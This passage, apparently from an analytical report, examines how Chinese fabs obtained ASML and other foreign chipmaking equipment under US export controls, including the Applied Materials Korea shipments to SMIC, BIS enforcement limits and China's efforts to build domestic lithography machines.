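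The backlog probably explains part of the increase, especially in 2023, but it explains less of what Chinese companies bought afterwards. According to the Select Committee, their orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero because of the new restrictions, while their orders for the NXT:1980i, an older model they could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Companies only waiting for delayed deliveries would have had little reason to switch models just as the rules changed.

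#### How many immersion machines China has

In September 2026, Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, published the most detailed count of immersion machines imported by Chinese-owned fabs. Brown is a former US export control official, and Khan is a former technology adviser at the White House and the Commerce Department. They want a complete ban on sales of immersion machines to China. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* reports their estimate that the fabs imported 343 from ASML between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were more advanced and about 45 were older.

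CTS estimates that Chinese fabs imported about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion in total. Those two years account for more than half of the 343 machines. The count excludes foreign-owned fabs and does not subtract machines that Chinese fabs have since retired or sold abroad.

Other estimates are close. In December 2026, Hindustan Times reported at least 340 machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023, though it may have been repeating the CTS count. In November, *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein, put the number in operation at about 350. A much higher figure, 600 machines in China by 2025, came from a mistranslation. ASML told Tom's Hardware that it had been describing its target for worldwide production capacity (*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, 2023).

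Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* points out that nobody can check CTS's yearly figures against ASML's published accounts. The figures are still plausible. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, so CTS's figure of 90 would be 70% of them, the same share the Select Committee calculated from data ASML had given it. But CTS may have based its estimate on the committee's figure, in which case the match doesn't independently confirm it.

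#### Stocks for future fabs

Some of these machines are for production lines that don't exist yet. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that CXMT and YMTC had enough ASML machines for three years of planned expansion, according to Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik*. If so, a ban on new lithography machines would do little to limit the two memory makers' growth before about 2029, as long as they could keep the machines working. They would still need etching, deposition and inspection tools for the new lines, and a shortage of any of these could leave the lithography machines idle.

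A machine in storage earns nothing, so an ordinary company would avoid buying one years early. Chinese chipmakers can more easily afford to because the state supports them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, judged that China's advanced logic fabs would not be viable without subsidies, but that the subsidies needed were tiny compared with what China had spent on industries such as steel and electric cars. A large stock of machines also provides spare parts. One industry executive said Chinese companies were already taking consumable parts from some machines to repair others, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

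Chinese purchases from ASML have since slowed. China's share of ASML's machine sales by value fell from 33% in 2025 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. Buyers who had already stocked up would probably order less, but Dutch licensing had also become stricter and China was trying to replace foreign machines. The share would also fall if customers elsewhere bought more while China bought the same amount. According to Gerke, ASML still shipped about €7.2 billion of equipment to China over the latest four quarters.

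### Buying from companies outside the United States

ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly follow Dutch and Japanese rules rather than American ones. Those rules cover certain machines and some buyers, but neither country restricts all equipment sales to the companies the United States has listed.

The Select Committee found that in fiscal 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to companies that were already restricted when they bought it, and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. The three American toolmakers together sold them $786 million, even though their total worldwide revenue was slightly larger than that of the two foreign companies.

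ASML's figure is a poor measure of the business that American firms lost to foreign rivals, because none of the three American companies makes lithography machines. Tokyo Electron is a better comparison because it competes with them directly in etching, deposition and other steps. It sold these buyers more than one and a half times as much as the three combined.

From fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2024, such sales more than tripled at ASML and Tokyo Electron combined, reaching 9% of worldwide revenue. Over the same period, they fell by 56% at the American companies, from 3.4% of worldwide revenue to 1.5%, according to the main text of the committee's report, although a footnote describes them as roughly steady.

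When the United States lists an existing customer, later sales to that customer count as restricted, even if the customer buys no more than before. The United States added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, which probably accounts for some of the increase, so the foreign companies did not necessarily pursue listed buyers more actively. An American listing also has a limited effect, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could mostly keep supplying a listed customer when American companies had to apply for a licence.

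Pengxinwei (PXW), a logic chip company in Shenzhen, was added to the list in the same month. Over the next two years, it planned to make advanced chips with foreign equipment. It was one of the 30 largest Chinese customers of both ASML and Tokyo Electron in 2022–24, but not of any of the American toolmakers. Early figures for 2025 suggest that the two companies' sales to restricted buyers fell below their 2024 level but stayed above their 2022 level.

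American toolmakers can also supply China from abroad. In 2025 Chinese fabs imported record volumes of American-brand equipment through Singapore and Malaysia while imports directly from the United States fell sharply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment*. These shipments can be lawful. Some American toolmakers have factories in Southeast Asia, and they can sell many of their machines without a licence to unlisted Chinese fabs that make older chips. The trade figures don't separate lawful sales from machines sent through a third country to evade the rules.

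### Buying through new or unlisted companies

The Entity List works best against buyers that BIS already knows. If BIS lists a chipmaker and the local government that owns it sets up another company a few kilometres away, the new company can order many of the same machines without an Entity List licence. The end-use control may not stop the sale either, because the seller has little evidence of what chips a company will make when it has not made any yet. By the time BIS has enough evidence to list the new company, the machines may already be installed.

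The Select Committee believes this has happened around Huawei, which it says directs a hidden network of fabs and equipment companies including PXW, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. A state investment company controlled by the city of Shenzhen owns PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, as well as SiCarrier, a toolmaker trying to replace ASML and other foreign suppliers. SiEn, based in Qingdao, is not part of this ownership group, but Huawei at least seriously discussed investing in it.

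The shared ownership is well documented in Chinese company records, but Huawei's control is harder to establish. As evidence of control, the committee relies partly on press investigations, including satellite images published by the Financial Times, but it also cites anonymous posts on Baidu, a Chinese internet platform. Huawei could be a close partner and customer of the companies without controlling them. For export controls, whether Huawei controls the companies matters less than whether they would make advanced chips for Huawei, which had been under American restrictions since 2019.

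BIS listed PXW in December 2022 but did not list SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn until two years later. In the meantime, all three became top-30 Chinese customers of every major toolmaker, including the American ones.

#### Lam Research's changing customers

Lam Research's figures are the committee's main evidence that sales moved from listed companies to new ones. Companies that were already restricted supplied 29% of Lam's China revenue in fiscal 2023 and 7% in fiscal 2024. Over the same period, the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39% ($1.7 billion) to 59% ($3.7 billion).

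The difference between the two measures is the revenue from companies that were unrestricted when they bought but were added to a list later. Their share of Lam's China revenue rose from about 10% in fiscal 2023 to about 52% in fiscal 2024. Their share of Tokyo Electron's rose less, from about 23% to 30%.

The committee says only that Lam "may have shifted some sales" from older customers to substitutes. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't show that the new buyers were acting for the old ones. A company equipping its first fab has to buy a lot of equipment at once, so SwaySure and the others would have become large customers in those years whether or not they were substitutes. The figures do show that the restrictions came late, since more than half of Lam's China revenue in fiscal 2024 came from companies that the US government would soon consider a security concern.

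#### Why ownership rules would not catch every substitute

The suspended affiliates rule would close only part of this gap, because it would not cover a listed company's new sister company unless their shared owner was also listed. Shenzhen's state investment company could therefore set up another fab after BIS listed PXW that the rule would not automatically cover.

The memory industry has a similar case. CXMT is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and four of the five toolmakers sold to it. Changxin Jidian, a Beijing memory company with the same ultimate owner, was on none of the three lists, and all five sold to it. The committee argues that the two companies support each other's work. CXMT was not on the Entity List when the committee reported, so whether the rules allowed sales to either company depended mainly on what its fabs made and what the sellers knew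 about it.

### Buying for an older process

The Select Committee calls machines "node-agnostic" if they can serve both older and advanced processes. These include many etchers, deposition tools, ion implanters and cleaning machines, as well as older immersion machines. BIS's countrywide restrictions cover more than three dozen other types of equipment, which only advanced fabs need.

The NXT:1980i is the most important example. ASML launched the first version in 2015 for chips at 40 nm and below, and many Chinese fabs have used it to make both advanced and older chips, according to the South China Morning Post. It can place patterns accurately enough for the repeated exposures that 7 nm chips require, though a fab that switches it from 28 nm to 7 nm will produce fewer wafers.

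According to a Center for a New American Security study reported by TrendForce (2025), China's continued access to older immersion machines is a greater risk than its attempt to copy EUV. The Dutch government began requiring licences for the NXT:1980i in September 2024, but it still approves some sales case by case. The American Enterprise Institute argues that controls should depend on what a lithography machine can produce rather than on what its buyer declares.

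#### How a machine can move to advanced production

CTS describes several ways equipment sold for an older process could later help make advanced chips. A company could upgrade the production line around the machine, or move the machine or some of its key parts to a restricted fab. It could also leave the machine where it is and move the wafers, so that one fab carries out some of the steps and another finishes the chips.

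The Select Committee has proposed regular inspections by toolmakers and location tracking for suitable machines. Tracking would show when a machine had moved to another fab, but not when the fab it was in had changed its process. Inspectors would be more likely to notice new recipes or extra equipment. They might still miss wafers that arrived half-finished from another site, unless the fab showed them its production records.

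A buyer's statement may later become untrue, as the reports about Hua Hong's Fab 6 suggest. SMIC has also been expanding plants in Beijing to make 14 nm and 7 nm chips, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. SMIC's Beijing business was among the largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers in 2022–24, but the sales figures don't show which process each machine was for.

#### Licences for SMIC

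The US government approved many sales to SMIC after adding it to the Entity List in 2020, because the presumption of denial covered little besides EUV equipment. The Select Committee obtained licensing data from two toolmakers it did not name.

| Toolmaker | Period | Applications | Approved | Denied | Pending | Returned without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | January 2021–December 2024 | 196 | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
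| Second company | January 2021–September 2024 | 66 | 39 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

BIS approved 57% of the applications and denied about 10%. The committee thinks the approved equipment was very likely not for advanced production. But much of the equipment for older chips can also be used for advanced ones, so a licence for such a machine could still free another one for advanced work elsewhere in the company.

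SMIC's expansion at 7 nm suggests that access to ordinary equipment matters. In *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, Zafar reports that industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that SMIC had eased a bottleneck in its 7 nm production by acquiring American deposition and other tools. This account doesn't show how SMIC acquired the tools. It could have bought them before the 2022 rules, obtained them under a licence for an older process, or received them in breach of the rules.

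### What the toolmakers earn and how they defend the sales

News reports give very different figures for China's share of ASML's business, partly because some count machines and others count revenue, which may or may not include services. The table gives each measure separately.

| China's share of | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five toolmakers' worldwide revenue (fiscal years) | About 25% | – | 39% | – | – |
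| ASML's total revenue | – | 26.3% | 36% | – | 19% (January–September) |
| ASML's machine sales, by value | About 15% | – | 41% | 33% | 19% (first quarter), 14% (second quarter) |
| ASML's lithography machines, by number | 29% | 44% | 59% | – | – |
| ASML's immersion machines, by number | 26% | 45% | 70% | – | – |

China's share of ASML's sales is higher by number of machines than by value because ASML sells it no EUV machines. ASML's most advanced EUV machines cost more than $200 million each, while an immersion machine costs less than half as much, according to TrendForce (2026). China could therefore buy most of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 and still account for well under half of ASML's revenue.

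ASML has said that most of the DUV machines it supplies to China are for older chips, Tom's Hardware reported in 2023. It told the Select Committee that its more advanced immersion machines could make 3–5 nm chips only with advanced etching and deposition equipment as well, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable".

China makes about two-thirds of all 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, according to Hindustan Times. Without new DUV machines, it could not expand that production, and the supply of older memory chips would suffer too. But even if nearly all of ASML's machines made such ordinary chips, moving a few to advanced production could still be a security concern. CTS estimates that a single NXT:1980i in a fully equipped fab could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips a year, though that estimate depends heavily on yield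 and on the rest of the fab.

Hindustan Times offers another defence of the sales, arguing that revenue from China funds the large research budgets that keep foreign toolmakers ahead of Chinese competitors. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron get an even larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does, so a sudden ban could leave them with less to spend on the next generation of machines.

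The Select Committee replies that the chips would still have to be made somewhere, so the toolmakers would sell the equipment to fabs in other countries. It quotes two chief executives who played down the risk in late 2022. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said excluding China from growth might cause a "temporary hiccup" but would not greatly change the company's outlook for 2030. KLA's Rick Wallace said customers who chose not to invest in China would move the investment elsewhere.

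Both were speaking before the surge in Chinese purchases, when the companies had less revenue at stake. Demand could eventually move to other countries, as they predicted, but new fabs take years to build, and the toolmakers have to pay for research in the meantime. Companies elsewhere might also never build replacements for fabs that Chinese companies had planned mainly with state money and for political reasons. The toolmakers could recover much of the lost business in the long run, but probably not all of it.

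## Shipping restricted equipment through other countries

An American toolmaker can lawfully supply many Chinese fabs from a factory in Asia, but sending a machine through another country doesn't by itself exempt it from American rules. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over machines that it had partly built in Massachusetts, finished in South Korea and sent to SMIC without a licence. This is the best-documented case of its kind, because BIS published its charges and quoted the company's internal emails in them.

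### How Applied Materials supplied SMIC from South Korea

The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the wafer. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), SMIC bought 180 machines of various kinds from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020, for about $1.4 billion. Applied Materials shipped most of them without needing a licence, and its implanters did not need one either until BIS restricted SMIC as a buyer.

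Applied Materials made the main modules of these implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and normally shipped them directly to SMIC. The outer enclosure and the wafer-loading unit came separately from Singapore, and each machine was complete only once installed in SMIC's fab.

In spring 2020 the company's trade compliance staff began to discuss finishing some implanters in South Korea, where a subsidiary refurbished used ones. They were preparing in case the US government restricted sales to SMIC and other customers on the grounds that they were military users. Under this "dual-build" plan, the company would start building each machine in Gloucester, then send the unfinished modules and the remaining parts to South Korea for assembly and testing.

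On 21 September 2020 Applied Materials made its last unlicensed shipment directly from Gloucester to SMIC. Four days later BIS sent the company an is-informed letter, which required a licence to supply SMIC with implanters and certain other goods because of the risk of military use. The next day a managing director at the implanter business told employees "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". On 18 December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to everything covered by the regulations.

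Applied Materials also applied for licences to keep shipping implanters from Gloucester. BIS was reviewing most applications for SMIC case by case, so it might have approved some of them. But the company was afraid to wait. It expected to lose $112–150 million a year if SMIC stopped buying its implanters, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC stopped buying from it altogether. A managing director warned in January 2021 that competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. SMIC was also pressing for the implanters, which it called the bottleneck in expanding its Beijing business.

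While the applications were still pending, Applied Materials enlarged the Korean site and sent the first machine from there in March 2021. By June 2022 it had shipped equipment for 54 implanters, worth about $118 million. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, each worth about $3.9 million, for a total of 56 violations and about $126 million of goods. The research company Kharon noted that BIS didn't explain why the two attempts failed.

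The machines went to SMIC subsidiaries in several Chinese cities. BIS did not specify which nodes the machines were for, and SMIC's processes at the time ranged from 350 nm to 7 nm, so it is unclear how much the shipments helped SMIC make advanced chips.

### Whether the work in Korea made the machines foreign

Applied Materials believed it did not need a licence for the Korean shipments. It reasoned that the work in Korea changed the machines enough to make them foreign products, which the regulations would not cover as long as their controlled American parts stayed within the 25% limit.

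Applied Materials borrowed its test of what counts as foreign from customs law. Customs officials often treat a product as coming from the country where it last went through a "substantial transformation", a fundamental change in its form or character. Applied Materials turned this test into a checklist that gave a lot of weight to the hours of labour in Korea. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when a machine met the checklist.

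BIS rejected this reasoning. The export regulations don't mention substantial transformation, and BIS held that the machines had remained American throughout. The Gloucester plant had started building them to fill SMIC's orders and had sent Korea virtually all the parts needed to finish them. Some of those parts were foreign-made, but the regulations cover anything physically in the United States, wherever it was made. Workers in Korea assembled and tested modules, but some modules were only stored there.

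The 25% limit did not apply because no foreign product existed. BIS added that even if the limit had applied, labour costs would not have mattered, since the calculation is based only on the value of the parts.

The regulations define neither "U.S. origin" nor "foreign made", and many companies used the customs test instead, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). BIS explained why these machines were American but did not say how much foreign work or how many foreign parts would have changed their origin. Collmann Griffin, a former BIS official, told Kharon that the customs test was a poor fit because tariffs mainly protect domestic industry, while export controls protect national security.

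Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) describes the evidence as showing "active evasion", while BIS wrote that Applied Materials had misunderstood the rules. The two descriptions are compatible. The company kept shipping implanters to every other customer from Gloucester, and even expanded production there, so it clearly set up the Korean line to avoid the restrictions on SMIC. It could still have believed that this was legal.

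The argument about origin would help less today, because the newer foreign direct product rule can require an American licence to ship even a wholly Korean machine to SMIC.

### The penalty and what it cost the company

Applied Materials admitted the conduct and settled on 11 February 2026 for $252,500,300. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, which BIS (2026) described as the legal maximum. According to Supply Chain Dive, BIS has imposed only one larger penalty, the $300 million Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for shipping hard disk drives to Huawei. Griffin told Kharon that BIS rarely imposes the maximum.

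The company must also audit its compliance with the rules on chipmaking equipment for China in 2026 and 2027, and send BIS the results by July of the following year. For three years, BIS can ban it from exporting anything covered by the regulations if it misses the payment or an audit. The company earned about 90% of its revenue abroad, so such a ban would be far more damaging than the fine. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there.

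Applied Materials (2026) attributed the violations to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations and announced that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had closed their own investigations without action. The Justice Department's investigation was criminal, according to Reuters' *US chip gear maker Applied Materials under criminal probe*. Criminal charges would have required proof that the company broke the rules wilfully, which is hard to establish when its staff had a legal theory and an accompanying checklist. Closing the investigations did not establish that the company was innocent, and neither agency has explained its decision.

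The fine made these sales unprofitable, but it was only about 1% of Applied Materials' $25.8 billion revenue in fiscal 2022, and much less than the company thought it could lose in a single year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. A toolmaker might therefore risk a fine years later to keep such a customer. The threat of an export ban, and of managers losing their jobs, is probably a stronger deterrent. SMIC paid none of the penalty, and the settlement does nothing to remove the machines from its fabs.

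### Parts, intermediaries and smaller cases

Most of the other cases involve much less valuable equipment, and some of it was already in China. In January 2026 BIS fined Exyte, a German engineering company, $1.5 million over parts for SMIC's Beijing fabs. Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* (2026) reports that Exyte's Shanghai affiliate arranged 13 deliveries from Chinese suppliers between March 2021 and March 2022. The deliveries contained 884 items worth about $2.8 million, including flowmeters, pressure sensors and devices that protect equipment from drops in voltage.

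These are ordinary industrial goods, which most Chinese companies can buy without a licence. The goods needed one here because the regulations covered them and SMIC was on the Entity List. Exyte's staff knew that SMIC was the customer but did not realise that the rules applied to a delivery within China. Exyte found and reported the violations itself, and was fined a little over half the value of the goods.

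Two American companies, Solventum and Coastal PVA Technology, settled with BIS in March and April 2026 for more than $1.5 million each, according to Kharon. Almost all of that year's cases up to then involved goods for SMIC. This probably reflects which cases BIS chose to investigate as well as where the goods were going. SMIC is well known and has been on the Entity List since 2020, so investigators can prove a violation more easily than with a new company whose ownership is obscure.

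In September 2025, BIS also added two Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology in Wuxi and Jicun Semiconductor Technology in Shanghai, to the Entity List. It accused them of illegally acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC and its Beijing business, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 32 to Entity List for Diverting Items to China, Russia* (2025). BIS needs only reasonable cause to list a company, so the listings are weaker evidence than a conviction or an admission.

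One case did end in a guilty plea. Lin Chen, a Chinese citizen, admitted helping to buy a machine for cutting up finished wafers for GaStone, a company in Chengdu that BIS had listed in 2014. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine*, Chen arranged the purchase from a small Californian manufacturer in December 2015, using the name of a trading company in Nanjing to hide that the machine was for GaStone. Prosecutors also charged Han Li, whom they believed to be in China (Justice Department's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme*).

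None of these cases involves the most advanced lithography machines. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, raised the possibility that one of ASML's EUV machines had reached China. ASML replied that none had, according to *US Probes Whether ASML's Advanced Chip Machine Ended Up In China* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. ASML is well placed to know, because it has sold relatively few EUV machines and its engineers maintain them, but it also has a strong interest in denying the allegation. No agency or court has established that a machine was diverted.

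The known illegal shipments are small compared with legal sales. The goods in the Applied Materials case were worth $126 million and were shipped over more than a year. That is about 0.3% of the $38 billion that the five largest toolmakers earned in China in fiscal 2024. Undetected shipments would raise the share, but they would have to be very large to approach what Chinese fabs buy legally.

### Why BIS catches few cases and punishes them late

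The known cases are probably not typical of all violations. Applied Materials, a listed American company, had to hand over its emails under subpoena, and Exyte reported itself. BIS has much less power over a trading company in China that has no American business to lose and keeps its records beyond BIS's reach. BIS can add the company to the Entity List, as it did with GMC and Jicun, but the people behind it may be able to register another one.

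BIS officers can visit a buyer's site in China only with the Chinese government's agreement, and advance notice of a visit gives the buyer time to prepare. If BIS can't complete a check, it can restrict the buyer, but that doesn't help it locate the machine. Some of the companies it listed in September 2025 were accused of evading checks.

Even a successful inspection may not reveal which chips a machine makes. Small parts are even harder to check, because hundreds of flowmeters and sensors are difficult to trace once installed in a fab. Second-hand machines may also change owners without the maker knowing.

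BIS also has limited money and staff for this work, and it must divide them among other kinds of smuggling, including the diversion of goods to Russia. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars were moved to China through shell companies and false paperwork, and contrasts the scale of this trade with the agency's small budget. Cases like Applied Materials take a lot of the agency's time. In that case, investigators had to follow dozens of machines through three countries and establish where individual parts had come from.

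The cases with known dates took years to resolve.

| Case | Illegal conduct | Outcome | Time from first violation to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer-cutting machine for GaStone | December 2015 | Guilty plea, 2024 | Almost 9 years |
| Applied Materials | November 2020–July 2022 | Settlement, February 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Exyte | March 2021–March 2022 | Settlement, January 2026 | 4 years 10 months |

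The delays had different causes. A grand jury indicted Chen in 2020, but American authorities could not make an arrest until Chen was in the United States in 2024. Applied Materials disclosed in October 2022 that it had received a subpoena, and its case took more than three years after that. Exyte's case was simpler and the company cooperated, but BIS did not settle it until almost four years after the last delivery.

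Chipmaking machines last a long time, so a buyer can benefit from an illegal purchase both before and after the case is resolved. SMIC had more than three and a half years to use the last implanters shipped from Korea before Applied Materials settled. In that time, SMIC made the 7 nm processor for Huawei's 2023 phone and began to expand its 7 nm production, though nobody has shown that it used these implanters for either.

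Faster penalties would still come after the machines had arrived. BIS can do more by stopping shipments before they leave, and for that it depends on the toolmakers, who know what they are building and for whom. Applied Materials' compliance system identified the shipments to SMIC, but the company's staff released them. Clearer rules on what makes a machine foreign would make that kind of mistake less likely, though they would do little to stop a buyer who lies to the toolmaker, as happened with the wafer-cutting machine.

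## Building Chinese replacements for foreign machines

A Chinese fab that buys foreign machines, legally or not, still depends on foreign companies for more machines and often for spare parts. The Chinese government wants to end this dependence by having Chinese companies make every machine a fab needs. They already supply many of the machines for etching, deposition and cleaning. They are far behind in lithography, although a state-owned company in Shanghai began making immersion DUV machines in small numbers in 2026.

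### What Chinese toolmakers sell

Naura, in Beijing, is China's largest toolmaker and sells machines for etching, deposition, heat treatment and cleaning. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 27.14 billion yuan (about $4 billion), compared with 6.05 billion yuan in all of 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. AMEC, the Shanghai company that Gerald Yin founded, is best known for etching machines, and its revenue and profit both grew by more than 30% in 2025. ACM Research, which specialises in cleaning machines, had sales of $901 million that year. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that a chipmaker with American operations had certified ACM's machines for its production line, which suggests that the machines can compete on quality.

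SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with close links to Huawei, was founded only in 2021. It showed about 30 machines at a trade fair in March 2025 and reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan of orders by September. One of its subsidiaries raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of its shares. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* notes that SiCarrier has hired aggressively from foreign competitors.

The memory maker YMTC, a large buyer of chipmaking equipment, got about half of it from American companies before US restrictions in 2022. YMTC is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

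In early 2026, however, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design software company Empyrean published a joint article that called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak". TrendForce reported that China has more than 180 companies working on wafer-processing equipment, and the executives wanted the state to consolidate the industry.

### The local share of the market

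The estimates all show Chinese suppliers quickly gaining share in their home market, but they differ on how much. The Select Committee published figures for 2020 and 2023, Hindustan Times reported others from the brokerage Bernstein, and Tom's Hardware gives those of China's semiconductor industry association.

| Year | Select Committee | Bernstein | Chinese industry association |
|---|---|---|---|
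| 2020 | 6% | – | – |
| 2021 | – | Under 10% | – |
| 2022 | – | – | About 10% |
| 2023 | 14% | – | – |
| 2025 | – | – | 35% |
| 2026 | – | Over 25% | – |

The association's figure for 2025 and Bernstein's for 2026 probably measure different things. The association counted what Chinese fabs bought, while Bernstein estimated all sales of chipmaking tools in China, which would include those to Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs there. The association also has an interest in reporting success, since 35% beat the government's target of 30%. By either figure, foreign companies still make most of the equipment that fabs in China buy. Chinese toolmakers sell very little outside China, and their worldwide share was 3.2% in 2023, according to the Select Committee.

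The association's totals don't show the large differences between types of machine. Chinese suppliers had more than 40% of the market in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography. These are shares of sales, so they don't measure how well the machines perform. A fab making 40 nm chips can use a Chinese etching machine that would be unsuitable for making 7 nm chips.

The local share is likely to keep growing because the government has required fabs since the end of 2025 to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Goldman Sachs forecasts that spending on wafer equipment in China will rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, according to TrendForce. If local suppliers' share of that market grew from a quarter to half over those two years, their annual sales would rise from about $11 billion to $30 billion. Foreign companies'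 sales would fall only from about $33 billion to $30 billion, so they might lose much of their market share with little loss of revenue.

### Why lithography is harder

Most of the 18% in lithography is machines for older chips and for packaging. An immersion machine combines several systems that are each hard to build, and it works only if they all correct for one another.

The light source is a laser that must produce billions of pulses with almost exactly the same wavelength and energy. The optics must focus this light on the wafer with almost no distortion. The Select Committee found that Chinese toolmakers lack optics as good as those Zeiss makes for ASML and have turned to less efficient designs. The stage carries the wafer under the lens. It must move fast, because a slow machine makes each chip more expensive to produce, and still place each exposure within a few nanometres of the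 right position.

Overlay is the error in lining up one pattern with another. ASML's best immersion machines keep it to 2.5 nm while processing 330 wafers an hour. Overlay matters even more in multi-patterning, because a second pass that is slightly out of place leaves some lines too close together and others too far apart.

A lithography machine made from good parts can still perform badly, because the lens warms up and changes shape as light passes through it, and wafers arrive slightly warped from earlier steps. Software has to predict these errors and move the lens and stage to cancel them, which takes measurements from a great many real wafers. @lithos_graphein, who has worked in lithography for 30 years, considers this data ASML's main advantage. ASML's machines in Chinese fabs produce data that the fabs can't access, and ASML uses it to improve later models.

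The same writer points out that Nikon builds immersion machines as good as ASML's but can't get them into advanced fabs. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts Nikon's share of the immersion market at 1.3% in 2024, with ASML holding the rest. A lack of data could explain Nikon's position, but so could fabs' reluctance to change suppliers. Either way, building a good machine would not be enough for a Chinese company.

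#### SMEE's two decades of work

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has struggled to find customers for most of its history. It was founded in 2002, when the government gave it the job of building a DUV machine. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a machine using 248 nm light, then dropped it because customers lost interest. In 2011 it built a prototype of a more advanced machine, for making 90 nm chips, but it has sold very few. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that academics had tested the country's lithography machines but no chipmaker had dared to run one in a fab.

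Fabs avoid the machine because it is unproven, and SMEE can't improve it without data from fabs. SMEE has succeeded with machines for packaging, where the patterns are much coarser, and moved that business into a separate company, AMIES, in 2025. SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no fab is known to have used it.

SMEE now reports more progress with simpler machines. In November 2026 it said that several of its dry machines, which work without the film of water, had processed more than 10 million wafers for leading Chinese chipmakers and were available over 92% of the time. *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, includes no independent check of these claims. At that availability, a machine handling 100 wafers an hour would process about 800,000 a year, so about a dozen machines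 could reach the total in one year, or fewer machines in several years. If the figure is right, SMEE has finally begun to collect data from production, though only on machines for undemanding layers.

### Chinese immersion machines in late 2026

Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier subsidiary, moved faster than SMEE. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine for 28 nm chips. The newspaper compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, released in about 2008.

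On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion machines. The next day, Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna, which is state-owned, was set up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital and has taken in engineers from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Its first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

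Reports differ on whether the fabs have the machines yet. The Information's sources expected deliveries later in the year, while DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. The fabs will use them for validation, running test wafers to find out whether the machine is accurate and reliable enough for production. Validation could take many months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

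Five machines a year is a small output to call "mass production." ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and wants to increase its capacity by 30% in 2027. That increase, about 39 machines, would be nearly twice the 20 that Aishengna plans to make that year. Those 20 would replace less than a quarter of the 89 NXT:1980i machines that Chinese fabs are thought to have imported in 2025.

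Aishengna's machine reportedly prints 28 nm chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Its speed and overlay accuracy are not public, so outsiders cannot judge the 7 nm claim. Most of its parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, so a new Japanese export restriction could delay production. Late deliveries by Chinese suppliers have limited output in 2026.

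Chinese companies have previously announced lithography breakthroughs that came to nothing, as CSIS has pointed out. This account is more credible than most because several news organisations had sources for it and SMIC had been testing an earlier machine for almost a year. The best evidence of success would be a second order from SMIC for machines to use in ordinary production.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

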